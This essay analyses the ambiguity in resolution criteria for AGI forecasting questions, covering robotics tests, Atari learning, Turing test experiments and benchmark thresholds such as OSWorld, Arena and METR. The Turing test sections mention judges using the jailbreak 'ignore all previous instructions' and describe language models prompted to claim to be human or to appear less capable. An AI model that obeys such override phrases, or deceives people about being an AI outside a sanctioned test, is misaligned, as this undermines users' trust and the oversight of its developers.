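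Under both texts, developers can also settle the question with a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can meet the criteria. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Huang didn't develop the model, and Brockman's remark wasn't about the tests in the questions, so neither statement comes close to meeting the condition. A harder case would be an apparently sincere announcement by a laboratory that its model could obviously pass all four tests, but that it wouldn't run them. People would disagree about whether such a confident statement was also credible.

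### Building the Ferrari

The robotics clause sets no numerical threshold for the robot's performance. The system must have "general robotic capabilities" of the type that could autonomously assemble a 1:8 model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a Formula One car, from human-readable instructions. It may have "appropriate actuators", meaning whatever motors and grippers the job needs. One demonstration is enough. The link to the maker's assembly guides now leads to an archived copy from January 2025, so the guides will still be available if the maker takes them down.

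Suppose a robot finishes the car but glues the rear wing on askew. The result is clearly satisfactory if the wing is half a degree out and clearly unsatisfactory if it is thirty degrees out, but careful people would disagree about some angles in between, or be unable to decide. This is ordinary first-order vagueness, and the question's author could easily reduce it, for example by requiring that every part in the instructions is attached and that the wheels turn.

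Now suppose the wing is straight, but a person handed the robot a screwdriver halfway through. It is then unclear whether the robot did the assembly "autonomously". Opening the box and laying out the parts probably doesn't spoil the demonstration, but steering the arm by remote control does. The allowance for actuators makes the screwdriver harder to judge. It is equipment if engineers bolt it to the robot's wrist beforehand, but it looks like help if they pass it across the table an hour later. A rule that nobody may touch the robot, the tools or the parts after the start would settle this.

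A robot that has practised on the same kit ten thousand times raises a different problem, because whether the robot qualifies may be unclear even if its performance is flawless and every fact about it is known. The clause accepts a single demonstration of "this ability". The robot has shown that ability if the phrase means assembling the car, but not if it means general robotic capabilities. The author could have chosen between these meanings in a sentence, much as the SAT clause in the weak question limits the number of past exams in the training data. The robotics clause is surely meant to exclude such a robot, but its wording leaves a decent case for Yes.

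Finally, the robot might build a different kit. Another 1:8 sports car with about as many parts is presumably "the equivalent", and a snap-together toy with twenty parts presumably isn't. Removing parts from the Ferrari one at a time gives a sorites series between these two cases. The clause also has two allowances, one for equivalent kits and one for "sufficiently similar" demonstrations. A developer could try to use both, for example with a robot that completes most of the work on a kit somewhat easier than the Ferrari. As with the two-point margin in the exam example, someone who grants each allowance in turn may accept a demonstration that neither would have justified alone.

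Recent factory robots are far from these borderlines. Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) reports that humanoid robots at the Chinese company Xiaomi's car plant succeed 98% of the time at a nut-fastening station, one percentage point below people, and 90% of the time at sorting console covers and folding bins. These are real cars, but fastening nuts at one station isn't assembling a car of any size, and it is little evidence of general ability.

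If assembling the Ferrari took 100 separate operations, and a robot performed each with a 98% success rate and no retries, it would complete the whole car in about 13% of attempts. At 90% per operation, it would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. This is a crude model, because real robots can often retry a failed step. But the clause accepts one demonstration and doesn't require a company to disclose its other attempts, so a company whose robot succeeded 13% of the time would need only seven or eight attempts on average to get a video it could publish.

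### One system or several

Both questions require a "unified" system and give the example of one that can explain its reasoning on an exam problem, or report its progress and identify objects during a game. The stated purpose is to exclude a system "cobbled together" from parts specialised for the listed tests.

A system can fit the example while defeating the purpose. Imagine a chatbot that sends the screen of *Montezuma's Revenge* to a separate program built only to play that game. The program keeps a log, and the chatbot reads it and remarks that it has just picked up a key in the fourth room. It reports its progress and identifies objects, as in the example, yet it is just the sort of assembly that the author wanted to keep out. At the other extreme, few people would object to a chatbot using a pocket calculator on an SAT problem. (They might object for other reasons, if the real exam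 forbids one.)

The word "cobbled" implies that a person assembled the system, which was a safe assumption in 2020. In 2026, four AI agents from Google DeepMind beat *Minecraft* in 27 hours by writing 2,783 programs of their own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. If the four agents were copies of one model, a resolver could count one system, four, or several thousand. This looks like open texture, because "unified" was adequate for systems that people assembled, but nobody had needed to decide what it meant for a system that builds its own parts.

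*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny 2026) describes a similar case involving a single model. Kenny had spent months building a harness for NetHack, a difficult dungeon game. The harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. GPT-6 Astra won in September 2026 with a harness it had written entirely by itself, though in January Kenny had thought that a meticulously handmade one was the way to win. If the same thing happened with *Montezuma's Revenge*, the purpose of the "unified" clause would favour Yes, because a model that can write a specialised tool whenever it needs one fits the phrase "applicable to many problems" very well. A Yes would be much more doubtful if people had filled the harness with knowledge of the game's 24 rooms.

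### What counts as learning a game

The weak question requires the system to "learn" *Montezuma's Revenge*. In January 2020, programs generally learned Atari games by playing them, often for an enormous number of rounds, so the limit of 100 hours was demanding. A current language model was probably trained on walkthroughs that give the position of every key. If it explored all 24 rooms on its first attempt, it would use far less than 100 hours of play, but it may have already learned the game from the walkthroughs.

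The clause's wording, "based on just visual inputs and standard controls", can be read in two ways. It could cover everything the system draws on, which would rule out using a walkthrough. Or it could cover only how the system perceives and plays the game, which would bar it from reading the game's memory but let it use anything it learned in training. The SAT clause favours the second, more permissive reading, because the author limited training data there but not here. This evidence is weaker if the author never considered that a system might have been trained on the game's manual, fan sites and source code.

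For comparison, Astra played NetHack "open book", with access to the source code, and still won only on its third attempt. Kenny chose the game because a model can explain a monster perfectly well and then fail to use that knowledge in play. So a model that has read about a game may still have to learn to play it. If it needed forty hours of practice after reading a walkthrough, it could fairly be said to have learned *Montezuma's Revenge*, but "learned" is a poor description of a model that needed no practice, even though that model would be more impressive.

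"Real-time play" has a similar difficulty. When Astra completed the puzzle game *Portal* in a run by a user called CozyBlaze, the game froze whenever the model needed to think, according to Notebookcheck. The run took about 24 hours, so it would have stayed under a 100-hour limit with or without the pauses. A slower model might spend 200 hours thinking and 20 hours moving, and would meet the limit only if the pauses didn't count. One natural conversion is to count frames. An Atari console draws about 60 a second, so 100 hours comes to 21.6 million frames, and a frozen game produces none. Counting frames gives "the equivalent of" an exact meaning, but it also excludes thinking time, which gives a language model a substantial advantage and is a strange reading of "real-time".

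### Four clauses at once

A system has to meet every clause, so a dispute about any one of them can delay the resolution. If each of the four clauses independently has a 5% chance of causing a serious dispute, the chance of at least one dispute is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. Counting "unified" as a fifth condition raises it to 22.6%.

The 5% is only an illustration, and it looks low for the robotics clause. Independence is also doubtful, because a developer who publishes nothing about its training and testing would invite disputes about several clauses at once. The chance of at least one dispute would be 5% if disputes always occurred together and 20% if no two ever did, so independence comes close to the worst case for four clauses.

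Requiring a system to meet every clause also hides disputes, because as long as it clearly fails one, the answer is No and nobody needs to decide the others. For the strong question, nobody has to rule on whether GPT-6 Astra is "unified" while it can't assemble a model car. The 18.5% therefore applies when somebody claims that a system has passed every clause, which is also when forecasters have the most at stake.

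As AI improves, some disputes over wording may end, but others can become harder to resolve. A system that scores 89.8% on a pronoun test causes trouble for the resolver, but a later one may score 97% and end the dispute. "Fewer than ten SAT exams" can be harder to apply to a more capable system, because newer models have generally read more and only the developer could check what. The same applies to "learn", because the best models are likely to have read the most about the game.

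The resolution date adds another complication, because both questions resolve to the day the successful system and its abilities were first publicly described, even if the judgement comes later. A committee could therefore debate a system for a year and then choose a date from before the debate began.

### Three out of four, by one count

On 14 February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, posted that AI had met three of the weak question's four tests. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay about an OpenAI agent that operates a web browser, also says that only the game remained and that the other tests were "long since saturated".

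As a summary of what AI can do, this is fair. As a reading of the criteria, it has two problems. The tally uses three models, and the question requires one system. AGI Society makes the general point in its assessment of Astra, where it warns against crediting one system with what several have done. This is easy enough to repair, since a newer model could presumably pass all three tests by itself. The limit on SAT exams is more stubborn. No score can show that a model had seen fewer than ten of them, and the summary of Mollick's post doesn't mention the condition. (It also gives the requirement as 75%, which is not the same as the 75th percentile.)

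Traders had noticed the obstacles earlier. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, one bet 500 units of play money on No "because of 'Montezuma's revenge' and 'unified system' requirements". The essay on the browser agent suggests that a "frankensteined" version of DreamerV3, a program that learns games by practising them, could probably get through *Montezuma's Revenge*. Even if it did, a program patched together in this way would probably not count as a unified system.

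Mollick returned to the subject on 10 March, citing a post by Stefan Schubert. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT came out in 2022. That is very odd if the question measures general progress in AI, but less so if the estimate mostly reflects when somebody will run a general-purpose model on an old Atari game under the stated limits, and whether Metaculus will accept the result.

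Recent estimates fit this explanation. In late October 2025, forecasters put the weak question at October 2027 and the strong one at June 2033. A copy of the Metaculus question list from between July and October 2026 shows both still open, with estimates of September 2027 and November 2030. The strong estimate had moved more than two and a half years earlier, and the weak one about six weeks. In early December 2026 the strong question was still open, and its roughly 1,900 forecasters put it at 15 April 2030. Another possible explanation is that the weak estimate was already close and had less room to move.

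People may not want to call a system AGI even if it meets the strong criteria. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, a very thinly traded market, gives a 76% chance that its author will think it absurd to call the system that resolves the question AGI. The author's rough standard is that only limits on scale and resources would stop the system from running a company or developing new medicines. A robot could build a flawless Ferrari and satisfy every resolver without meeting that standard.

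## Turing test experiments and the criteria they were meant to satisfy

Both Metaculus AGI questions include a Turing test. Since 2025, researchers have run several Turing tests in which people did no better than chance at telling a language model from a person, but forecasters disagree about whether any of them counts as a pass. Much of the disagreement stems from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal for the test. Jones and Bergen (2026) point out in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that he didn't specify whether the judges should be experts or how much they should know about the other participants. Three later sets of rules fill these gaps in different ways.

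### Three sets of pass conditions

The Loebner Prize, first held in 1991, was an annual contest that gave a bronze medal to the program judges found most human. A silver medal, worth $25,000, was reserved for a program that could pass as a person in a text conversation, but no program ever won it. The organisers kept changing the format. Under the 2006 rules, each judge talked to a program and a person, then divided 100 points between them according to how human each seemed (Loebner Prize, 2005). A program would win silver if two judges gave it more points than the person. In 2008, a program could win silver by fooling half the judges in five-minute conversations, according to TechNewsWorld. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) reports that the 2018 contest used the same fraction but gave judges 25 minutes. The 2019 contest, which was the last, had no judging panel of this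 kind and no human competitors.

TechNewsWorld also reported that a computer passes the Turing test if it convinces 30% of the judges. The 2008 winner, Elbot, came close by fooling three of twelve. But Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) note in *Who are you?* that the 30% figure comes from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000 and was never his criterion for passing.

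*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the terms of Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor. Three judges each interview a computer and three human "foils", for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the foils. A three-person committee chooses the judges and foils, with one member from each bettor's side and one from the middle ground.

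In July 2022, Metaculus opened a question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test and defined each adjective. A test is "long" if it lasts two consecutive hours, "informed" if all the judges and human participants have an expert-level understanding of current AI and how it fails, and "adversarial" if they all do their best to expose the machine. The question resolves when somebody publishes a credible report of a pass, if Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed.

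| Rules | Length | Judges | Human participants | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner Silver, 2006 | 27 minutes per pair | 4 | 4 | Two judges score the program above the person |
| Loebner Silver, 2008 | 5 minutes | 12 | One per comparison | Fool half the judges |
| Loebner Silver, 2018 | 25 minutes per pair | 4 | 4 | Fool half the judges |
| Kurzweil–Kapor | 2 hours per interview | 3 | 3, strangers to the judges | Fool two judges and match the median rank of two foils |
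| Metaculus long test | At least 2 consecutive hours | AI experts, any number | AI experts, any number | Half the judges rate the AI more human than at least 20% of the people |

The Metaculus pass rule is exact, but how hard it is to meet depends on the number of human participants. With five participants, the AI only has to beat one of them, so it passes if half the judges name a person as their best guess for the machine. A judge guessing at random would name a person five times out of six. With six participants, the AI has to beat two, because one in six is less than the required 20%. With only one participant, it has to beat that person. Whoever designs the test can therefore make it easier or harder without breaking any numerical rule, and the only safeguard is the administrators' opinion of whether the test is "well-designed".

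The two-hour minimum is also ambiguous. In the bet, each interview lasts two hours. On Metaculus, the AI must communicate "with judges" for two consecutive hours, which could mean two hours with each judge or fifteen minutes with each of eight judges.

### The GPT-4.5 experiment

The best-known result comes from Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, whose final version appeared in a journal in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid participants from the research recruitment site Prolific. Each participant played four rounds as a judge and four as a human witness. Judges chatted with a person and an AI system simultaneously on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. They analyzed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

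The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot included to check that judges were paying attention. The researchers gave the language models one of two prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, and gave it some context, such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

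With the persona prompt, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games and LLaMa in 56%. With the basic prompt, the figures were 36% and 38%. Judges picked GPT-4o, which had only the basic prompt, in 21% of games, slightly less than ELIZA's 23%.

Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute conversations and 205 new participants. They used GPT-5 with the persona prompt because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges took GPT-5 for the human in 89 of 150 games (59%). LLaMa again scored 56%, while ELIZA dropped to 17%. The extra time helped judges recognise ELIZA, but they still couldn't pick out the language models.

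In these experiments, a system passes if judges don't do significantly better than chance at identifying the human. A small sample makes passing easier, because detecting a modest difference takes many games. With the basic prompt, for example, GPT-4.5 won 42% of its 76 games on Prolific, which is not significantly below half, and 28% of its 65 games against the students, which is significantly below half. Almost the same system therefore passed in one group and failed in the other. The small samples don't explain the 73% result, which is significantly above half in both groups.

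### Longer conversations and closer acquaintances

A test in Finland came closer to the length that the bet requires. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) preregistered a prediction that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail in Finnish, a language with much less training data than English. They gave the model a description of the experiment and had it write its own prompt, rather than writing a persona for it. The 36 games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong, and the researchers counted three as undecided because those judges had marked their answers as uncertain.

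The games involved less questioning than their length in minutes suggests. Each participant both acted as a judge and answered another judge's questions during the same session, and judges asked about five questions on average. In the fifteen-minute experiment, the median conversation had 22 messages. Under a criterion that counts only minutes, the Finnish test would be much longer, even though its judges may have had less evidence.

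Wellyanto and colleagues made the test harder by asking a system to imitate a specific person. They gave it ten years of one author's messages and had 20 of that author's friends and colleagues try to tell the two apart in ten minutes. The judges chose the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. Each round had an assigned topic, partly to prevent questions such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" This restriction makes sense for an experiment on conversational style, but it would probably keep the game from counting as "adversarial" on Metaculus, where judges must do their best to identify the machine.

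The shortest of the recent tests used three-minute group chats. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into rooms of four without telling them how many of the others were human. Some of the models passed for people.

### Which conditions the results meet

None of these results meets the terms of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet or the Metaculus question. Even the longest Finnish game was twenty minutes short of two hours, and none of the researchers set out to recruit AI experts as judges. Kurzweil has also been strict about claims that would help him. When people announced in 2014 that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, he found it lacking and posted a transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

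The weak AGI question depends on the Loebner Silver standard, but its author didn't specify which year's format counts. GPT-4.5 fooled well over half its judges in five-minute conversations, so it seems to have met the 2008 standard, but those conversations were far too short for the 2006 or 2018 format. The problem is mostly ambiguity rather than vagueness, since each year's rules were exact, and the author could have fixed it by naming a year.

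Only the Finnish games were long enough for the 2018 format, and their result was borderline. Of the 36 judges, 16 were wrong and three were uncertain, so ChatGPT 5.2 fooled half of them, or 18, only if at least two of the uncertain judges also picked the machine.

In the experiment with the author's friends, whether the system passes depends on the pass rule. The system fooled 7 of 20 judges, so it fails any rule that requires fooling half. But 13 correct answers out of 20 is not significantly better than guessing, so it would pass under Jones and Bergen's rule. Wellyanto and colleagues don't claim a pass, and they warn that their sample was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

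### The arithmetic of "reliably"

The weak AGI question requires a system to pass "reliably", and a trader on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market about a "high quality" Turing test, wondered what percentage that word would mean. Suppose an AI has an independent 0.3 probability of fooling each of three judges. It fools all three with probability 0.3³, or 0.027, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7, or 0.189. It therefore fools at least two, and so passes, in 21.6% of tests, which is clearly not reliable. But the probability of failing ten tests in a row is 0.784¹⁰, or about 9%, so a developer who ran ten tests would have a 91% chance of at least one pass to announce. In the format of the bet, ten tests would take 240 hours of interviews, which is not much for an AI company.

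One such pass would satisfy the Turing test clause in the strong AGI question, which accepts a single demonstration. It could also settle the Metaculus long test question, which resolves on the first credible report of a pass. Administrators could refuse to count a pass that a developer had picked out of ten attempts, but only if they knew about the other nine.

The bet leaves a similar point open. Each session must include at least three trials, but Kurzweil's rules don't specify how to combine the results. If one pass in three trials is enough, the AI in this example has a 52% chance of success. If it needs two passes, the chance is 12%, and if it needs all three, the chance is 1%. (These figures ignore the ranking test, which could only lower them.) The committee can write detailed procedures, so it may choose among these readings, possibly after the bettors have seen what the systems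 can do.

A strict reading of "reliably" has the opposite problem. According to the essay on the Loebner Silver Prize, even a perfect bot would sometimes lose by chance. If judges can't tell a program from a person, the program wins half its comparisons, and it has only a 69% chance of winning silver by beating the person with at least two of four judges. To win silver in nine contests out of ten, it would have to win about 68% of its comparisons, which means that judges would have to find it *more* human than people. GPT-4.5 did better than that, though with lay judges and five-minute chats. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, had a 23% win rate, which would give it a 23% chance of silver in any one contest, so it would eventually satisfy a clause that accepted a single success.

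### How expert the judges must be

Traders on *AGI When?* discussed the GPT-4.5 result soon after it came out. One thought it was strong evidence that AI could already pass the full test or soon would. Another, who had tried the experiment online, replied that the participants were "not exactly smart". A third believed that "high quality" meant AI experts as judges, foils with science PhDs, and interviews lasting hours. The market's text requires none of these conditions. It cites the bet and a Metaculus question as "proposed testing criteria" and states that its own criteria are still a draft.

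The evidence on whether expertise helps judges spot the AI is mixed. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), which reports an earlier test, found that judges who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were more accurate. Neither factor had a consistent effect in the GPT-4.5 experiment, and knowledge of language models made no significant difference in the fifteen-minute experiment. Newer models may no longer make the mistakes that knowledgeable people used to look for. But the volunteers in these studies described their own knowledge, and the researchers leave tests with recruited experts to future work.

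The judges' tactics give some reason to think that experts would do better. In the GPT-4.5 experiment, the judges who typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, were the most accurate. Most judges made small talk instead. In Finland, judges who relied on colloquial language were wrong more often than right, apparently because they didn't expect a machine to use slang. Those who probed the known limits of language models did better, but they made only 24 of the 178 individual judgements.

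"Expert-level understanding" is also vague. It could refer to experience training language models or experience judging Turing tests, and a person may have only one of these. The Metaculus definition mentions the ways AI systems fail, so someone who has judged hundreds of tests has a reasonable claim to be an expert, but it is unclear how many tests would be enough.

The bet doesn't require experts, but one of its eligibility rules has become harder to apply. The judges and foils must be humans whose intelligence "has not been enhanced" by machine intelligence, including by an external computer. In 2002 this was presumably meant to exclude cyborgs and people getting help during the interview. By 2026, 55 of the 66 people who signed up for the Finnish test were using language models at least once a month. It is unclear whether a judge who learned to write and argue with a chatbot's help has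 had their intelligence enhanced by a machine. There was little reason to ask this when Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on the terms, which makes the rule a good example of open texture.

### Refusing to lie and seeming too clever

Without any prompt, a language model would fail the Turing test simply because it would admit to being an AI. Cameron Jones, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, calls the test "a game about lying for the models". One Manifold trader argued that nobody would ever train an AI to lie as much as the bet requires, so Kurzweil should lose under its literal terms. The experiments count against this prediction, at least for short conversations, because GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 pretended to be human when told to, and ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own instructions for doing so.

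A safety rule could still expose a model partway through a two-hour interview, for instance if a judge asks it to say something taboo and it declines like a typical chatbot. Under the literal wording of all three sets of rules, this is a failure, because the verdict depends only on whether the judges were fooled. The terms of the bet allow every candidate to invent a life story, so a system has no excuse if its developer forbids it to lie.

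*AGI When?* resolves to the year in which a system "capable of passing" exists. A model that refuses to pretend to be human may still have that capability, and its developer may be able to remove the refusal with further training. The resolver would then have to judge a version that nobody has tested.

Knowing too much can also reveal that a witness is a model. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the Loebner bronze medal several times, gave the example of asking for the population of Norway, where "no idea" is a more human answer than the exact figure, though a less intelligent one. Judges in the GPT-4.5 experiment seem to have used this clue well, since verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate.

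A trader on the Manifold market recalled somebody suggesting that Kapor would violate the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory because the AI was obviously cleverer than a person. The trader disagreed because Kapor stresses in his essay how hard it is to imitate a human precisely. The trader seems right about what Kapor meant. But the rules can also be changed if they conflict with Turing's aim of detecting "human-level intelligence", so Kurzweil's side would have an argument to make to the committee. The dispute may never arise, because a model can be prompted to appear less intelligent than it is.

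### If nobody runs the test

Another trader on *AGI When?* asked whether any committee was planning to hold the tests. The rules of the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor provide for a final session in 2029. Kurzweil or a committee member can call an earlier session but has to raise the money for it, and the Long Now Foundation doesn't have to conduct more than two before the final one. Kapor wins if no computer has passed by the end of 2029, even if a system that could have passed was never entered.

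The Metaculus question has no scheduled test and stays open until 2100, so its forecasters have to predict when somebody will organize a test with expert judges, as well as when an AI could fool them. This may explain a gap between two forecasts from October 2025. On Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?*, 525 forecasters gave an 85% chance of a pass. The long test's median estimate of May 2029 implies a chance not far above 50% by the same deadline, even though the bet has the harder pass rule. The expert-judge requirement could explain some of the difference, but the bet's guaranteed test date probably matters too.

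*AGI When?* only requires that a system be capable of passing, so the market could in principle resolve without a test. But someone would still have to decide which year's model was the first that could have passed, and the draft criteria include no method for deciding. One trader thought the most likely way for any of these markets to resolve was for Kurzweil or Kapor to concede before anyone held a test.

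## Benchmark measurements at a threshold

A Turing test needs judges, human participants and somebody to organise it. A benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, is much easier to run, and AI companies and independent testers regularly publish scores. "Scores at least 90% on benchmark B" is therefore about the most exact-looking criterion a question writer can choose. The number is exact, but one system can get several different scores depending on how people run the test. The criterion leaves open:

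- which version of the benchmark counts
- whether the test items are public or hidden
- how many attempts the system gets
- which tools and prompts it can use
- how much computing it can use
- who runs the test
- whether a score counts if the system trained on the answers
- whether a later correction to the answer key changes the result.

A model's score can depend considerably on who runs the test. OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, while the research group Epoch AI recorded a best score of about 18.7% for o3. A 2025 forecasting survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, gave participants OpenAI's figure as a starting point but used Epoch AI's tests to settle the question.

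### Measurement error and vagueness

Suppose a system answers about 90% of 273 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 273), or about 1.8 percentage points. This is the typical gap between the score on the sample and the success rate on the whole pool. If two systems each took a separate test of this size, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. Scores of 89% and 91%, five or six questions apart, are therefore only weak evidence that one system is better.

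A question about the observed score still has a definite answer once the run is fixed, because 246 correct answers reach 90% and 245 do not. As in the exam example, the uncertainty is about the system, not the wording. A question about the success rate on the whole pool would be harder to settle, but only because the evidence is limited. Testing about 3,600 questions would reduce the standard error to half a percentage point.

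Resolution criteria are ambiguous if a system is run several times and they don't say which run counts. Language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested each of five AI agents once on 50 physics problems under each set of conditions, and warns that another run could produce a different score. If a system gets 246, 241 and 244 of the 273 questions right in three runs, it has reached 90% once but not on average. Both readings are exact, so the question writer only has to pick one. Criteria that admit "fair" or "realistic" runs are vague, because some runs are neither clearly fair nor clearly unfair.

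### Which OSWorld score counted

The AI Digest survey included a question of this kind about OSWorld, a set of 361 simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. Manifold's copy of the question, *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, accepted any method that met "realistic deployment constraints" and gave the AI no unfair advantage over the people who had taken the test. The AI's computing could not cost more than a person's wages for the same work. The rules also excluded PASS@k, a procedure that automatically grades k outputs and keeps the best, because the human participants apparently had one attempt and no access to the grader.

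In July 2025, OSWorld's developers released OSWorld-Verified, which changed most of the tasks. A trader compared scores on the two versions and found that they did not consistently rise or fall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26% to 28% on the original and about 36% on the new version, while an OpenAI agent went from 36% to about 31% when allowed 100 steps. Eli Lifland, the forecaster settling the question, initially said it should resolve on the original "as best we can estimate", and that if the developers couldn't supply a score, it should resolve to a best guess or N/A. Another trader later reported that Verified scores counted.

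The same trader concluded that an agent listed with "N=10" didn't break the ban on PASS@k, because it explored branches of a shared plan, completed only one, and had no grader to identify the correct one. A person also considers several approaches before acting. This is a good argument that the agent complied with the wording of the ban, but the agent may still have had an unfair advantage. Considering two possible next steps is surely fair, and there is no obvious number of branches at which it becomes unfair.

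Epoch AI's article on the survey originally gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. The first figure would have fallen in the 60% to 70% range of the Manifold market, which resolved to 70% to 80%. Similar problems arose in grading *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI. *Checking in on AI-2027* compared the scenario's OSWorld forecast with OSWorld-Verified scores before a reader pointed out that the forecast referred to the original OSWorld. The author then found an "N=10" score that was higher than the scenario had projected.

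Even a complete set of rules about runs would leave some vagueness in the benchmark itself. In a review of OSWorld, two authors at Epoch AI disagreed about an instruction to align "the first textbox" on a slide. One thought it was fatally ambiguous, and the other thought the intended reading was a reasonable guess. The grading program still produces an exact result because its author chose a reading in advance.

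### Ties, settings and special entries on Arena

Markets that use Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, avoid some of these problems because they can refer to one number on one page at one minute. The market's author still has to choose the page's settings. In 2025, Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* specified that style control was off, whereas the December market left it on. When Arena introduced style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first on hard prompts.

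Question writers also choose how to handle ties. The December market would have broken a tie by alphabetical order, but in Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?*, a tie for first was enough for Yes. If Google and xAI had tied for first, a bet on xAI would have lost in the first market and won in the second.

Arena also changed how it handles ties. The site, then called LMArena, used to show ties in the rankings whenever the confidence intervals around the scores implied them. Under the new method, Arena gives each model a unique rank based on its score and separately reports the range of ranks the model could have. The same votes could therefore put several models in first place under the old method but only one under the new. A market question about which model is "ranked first" is ambiguous if it doesn't specify the method.

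It can also be unclear which model a score belongs to. In April 2025, Meta entered a model on Arena as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Willison (2025) quotes the site's explanation that this version was customised to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the publicly available version and changed its policy. A question about "Llama 4's Arena score" could have referred to either version's score, although the public couldn't download the experimental one.

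Researchers quoted on Willison's weblog learned from the leaderboard's organisers in 2024 that some companies also tested several variants privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that entering more models may help a company select a better one, but selection can also inflate a score. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and chance errors in their scores have a standard deviation of five points. The highest score will be about 7.7 points too high on average. If the company publishes that score without collecting new votes, the published score may cross a threshold that is above every variant's true score.

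### Time horizons with wide intervals

METR, which tests what AI systems can do, publishes the 50% time horizon, a measure that forecasters use heavily. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the main researchers wrote that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

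The horizon comes from a curve fitted to a model's results on about 230 tasks, each of which the model typically attempts eight times (METR, 2026). METR models the chance of success on a task of length t as 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ), where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Other reasonable curves change the estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5.

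A market can resolve cleanly by using METR's published figure. In Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?*, a trader noted that METR had published a time horizon of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval reaching 98 hours, and that only the 14.5 mattered. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the figure to about 12 hours. Both figures fell in the market's range of 8 to 16 hours. But METR also considers it reasonable to use only the private tasks, which gave an estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes, in the range below.

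The market's criteria weren't vague, but its resolution depended as much on METR's calculations as on the model. This is more noticeable when the ranges are narrow. Manifold's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 METR 50% time horizon* has ranges only half an hour wide, and Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* has separate thresholds at 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 hours. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* nevertheless gave a 96% chance that the horizon would exceed 20 hours. They could be right about the number METR will publish even if it is little evidence of whether the true horizon is 15 hours or 25.

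Changing the tasks can also move a model across a threshold. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The earlier estimate for GPT-5 was about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the new tasks would have taken it past a three-hour threshold without any change to the model.

The word "double" is no more exact than the baseline it is measured from. Traders on Manifold's *Will METR's "50%-task-completion time horizon" SotA double in under 7 months?* disagreed about whether to measure from the best existing model, which was already above the trend, or from the trend line. After one trader objected, the question's author updated the criteria to use the trend line, and another trader then argued for the best model.

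### Correcting the answer key

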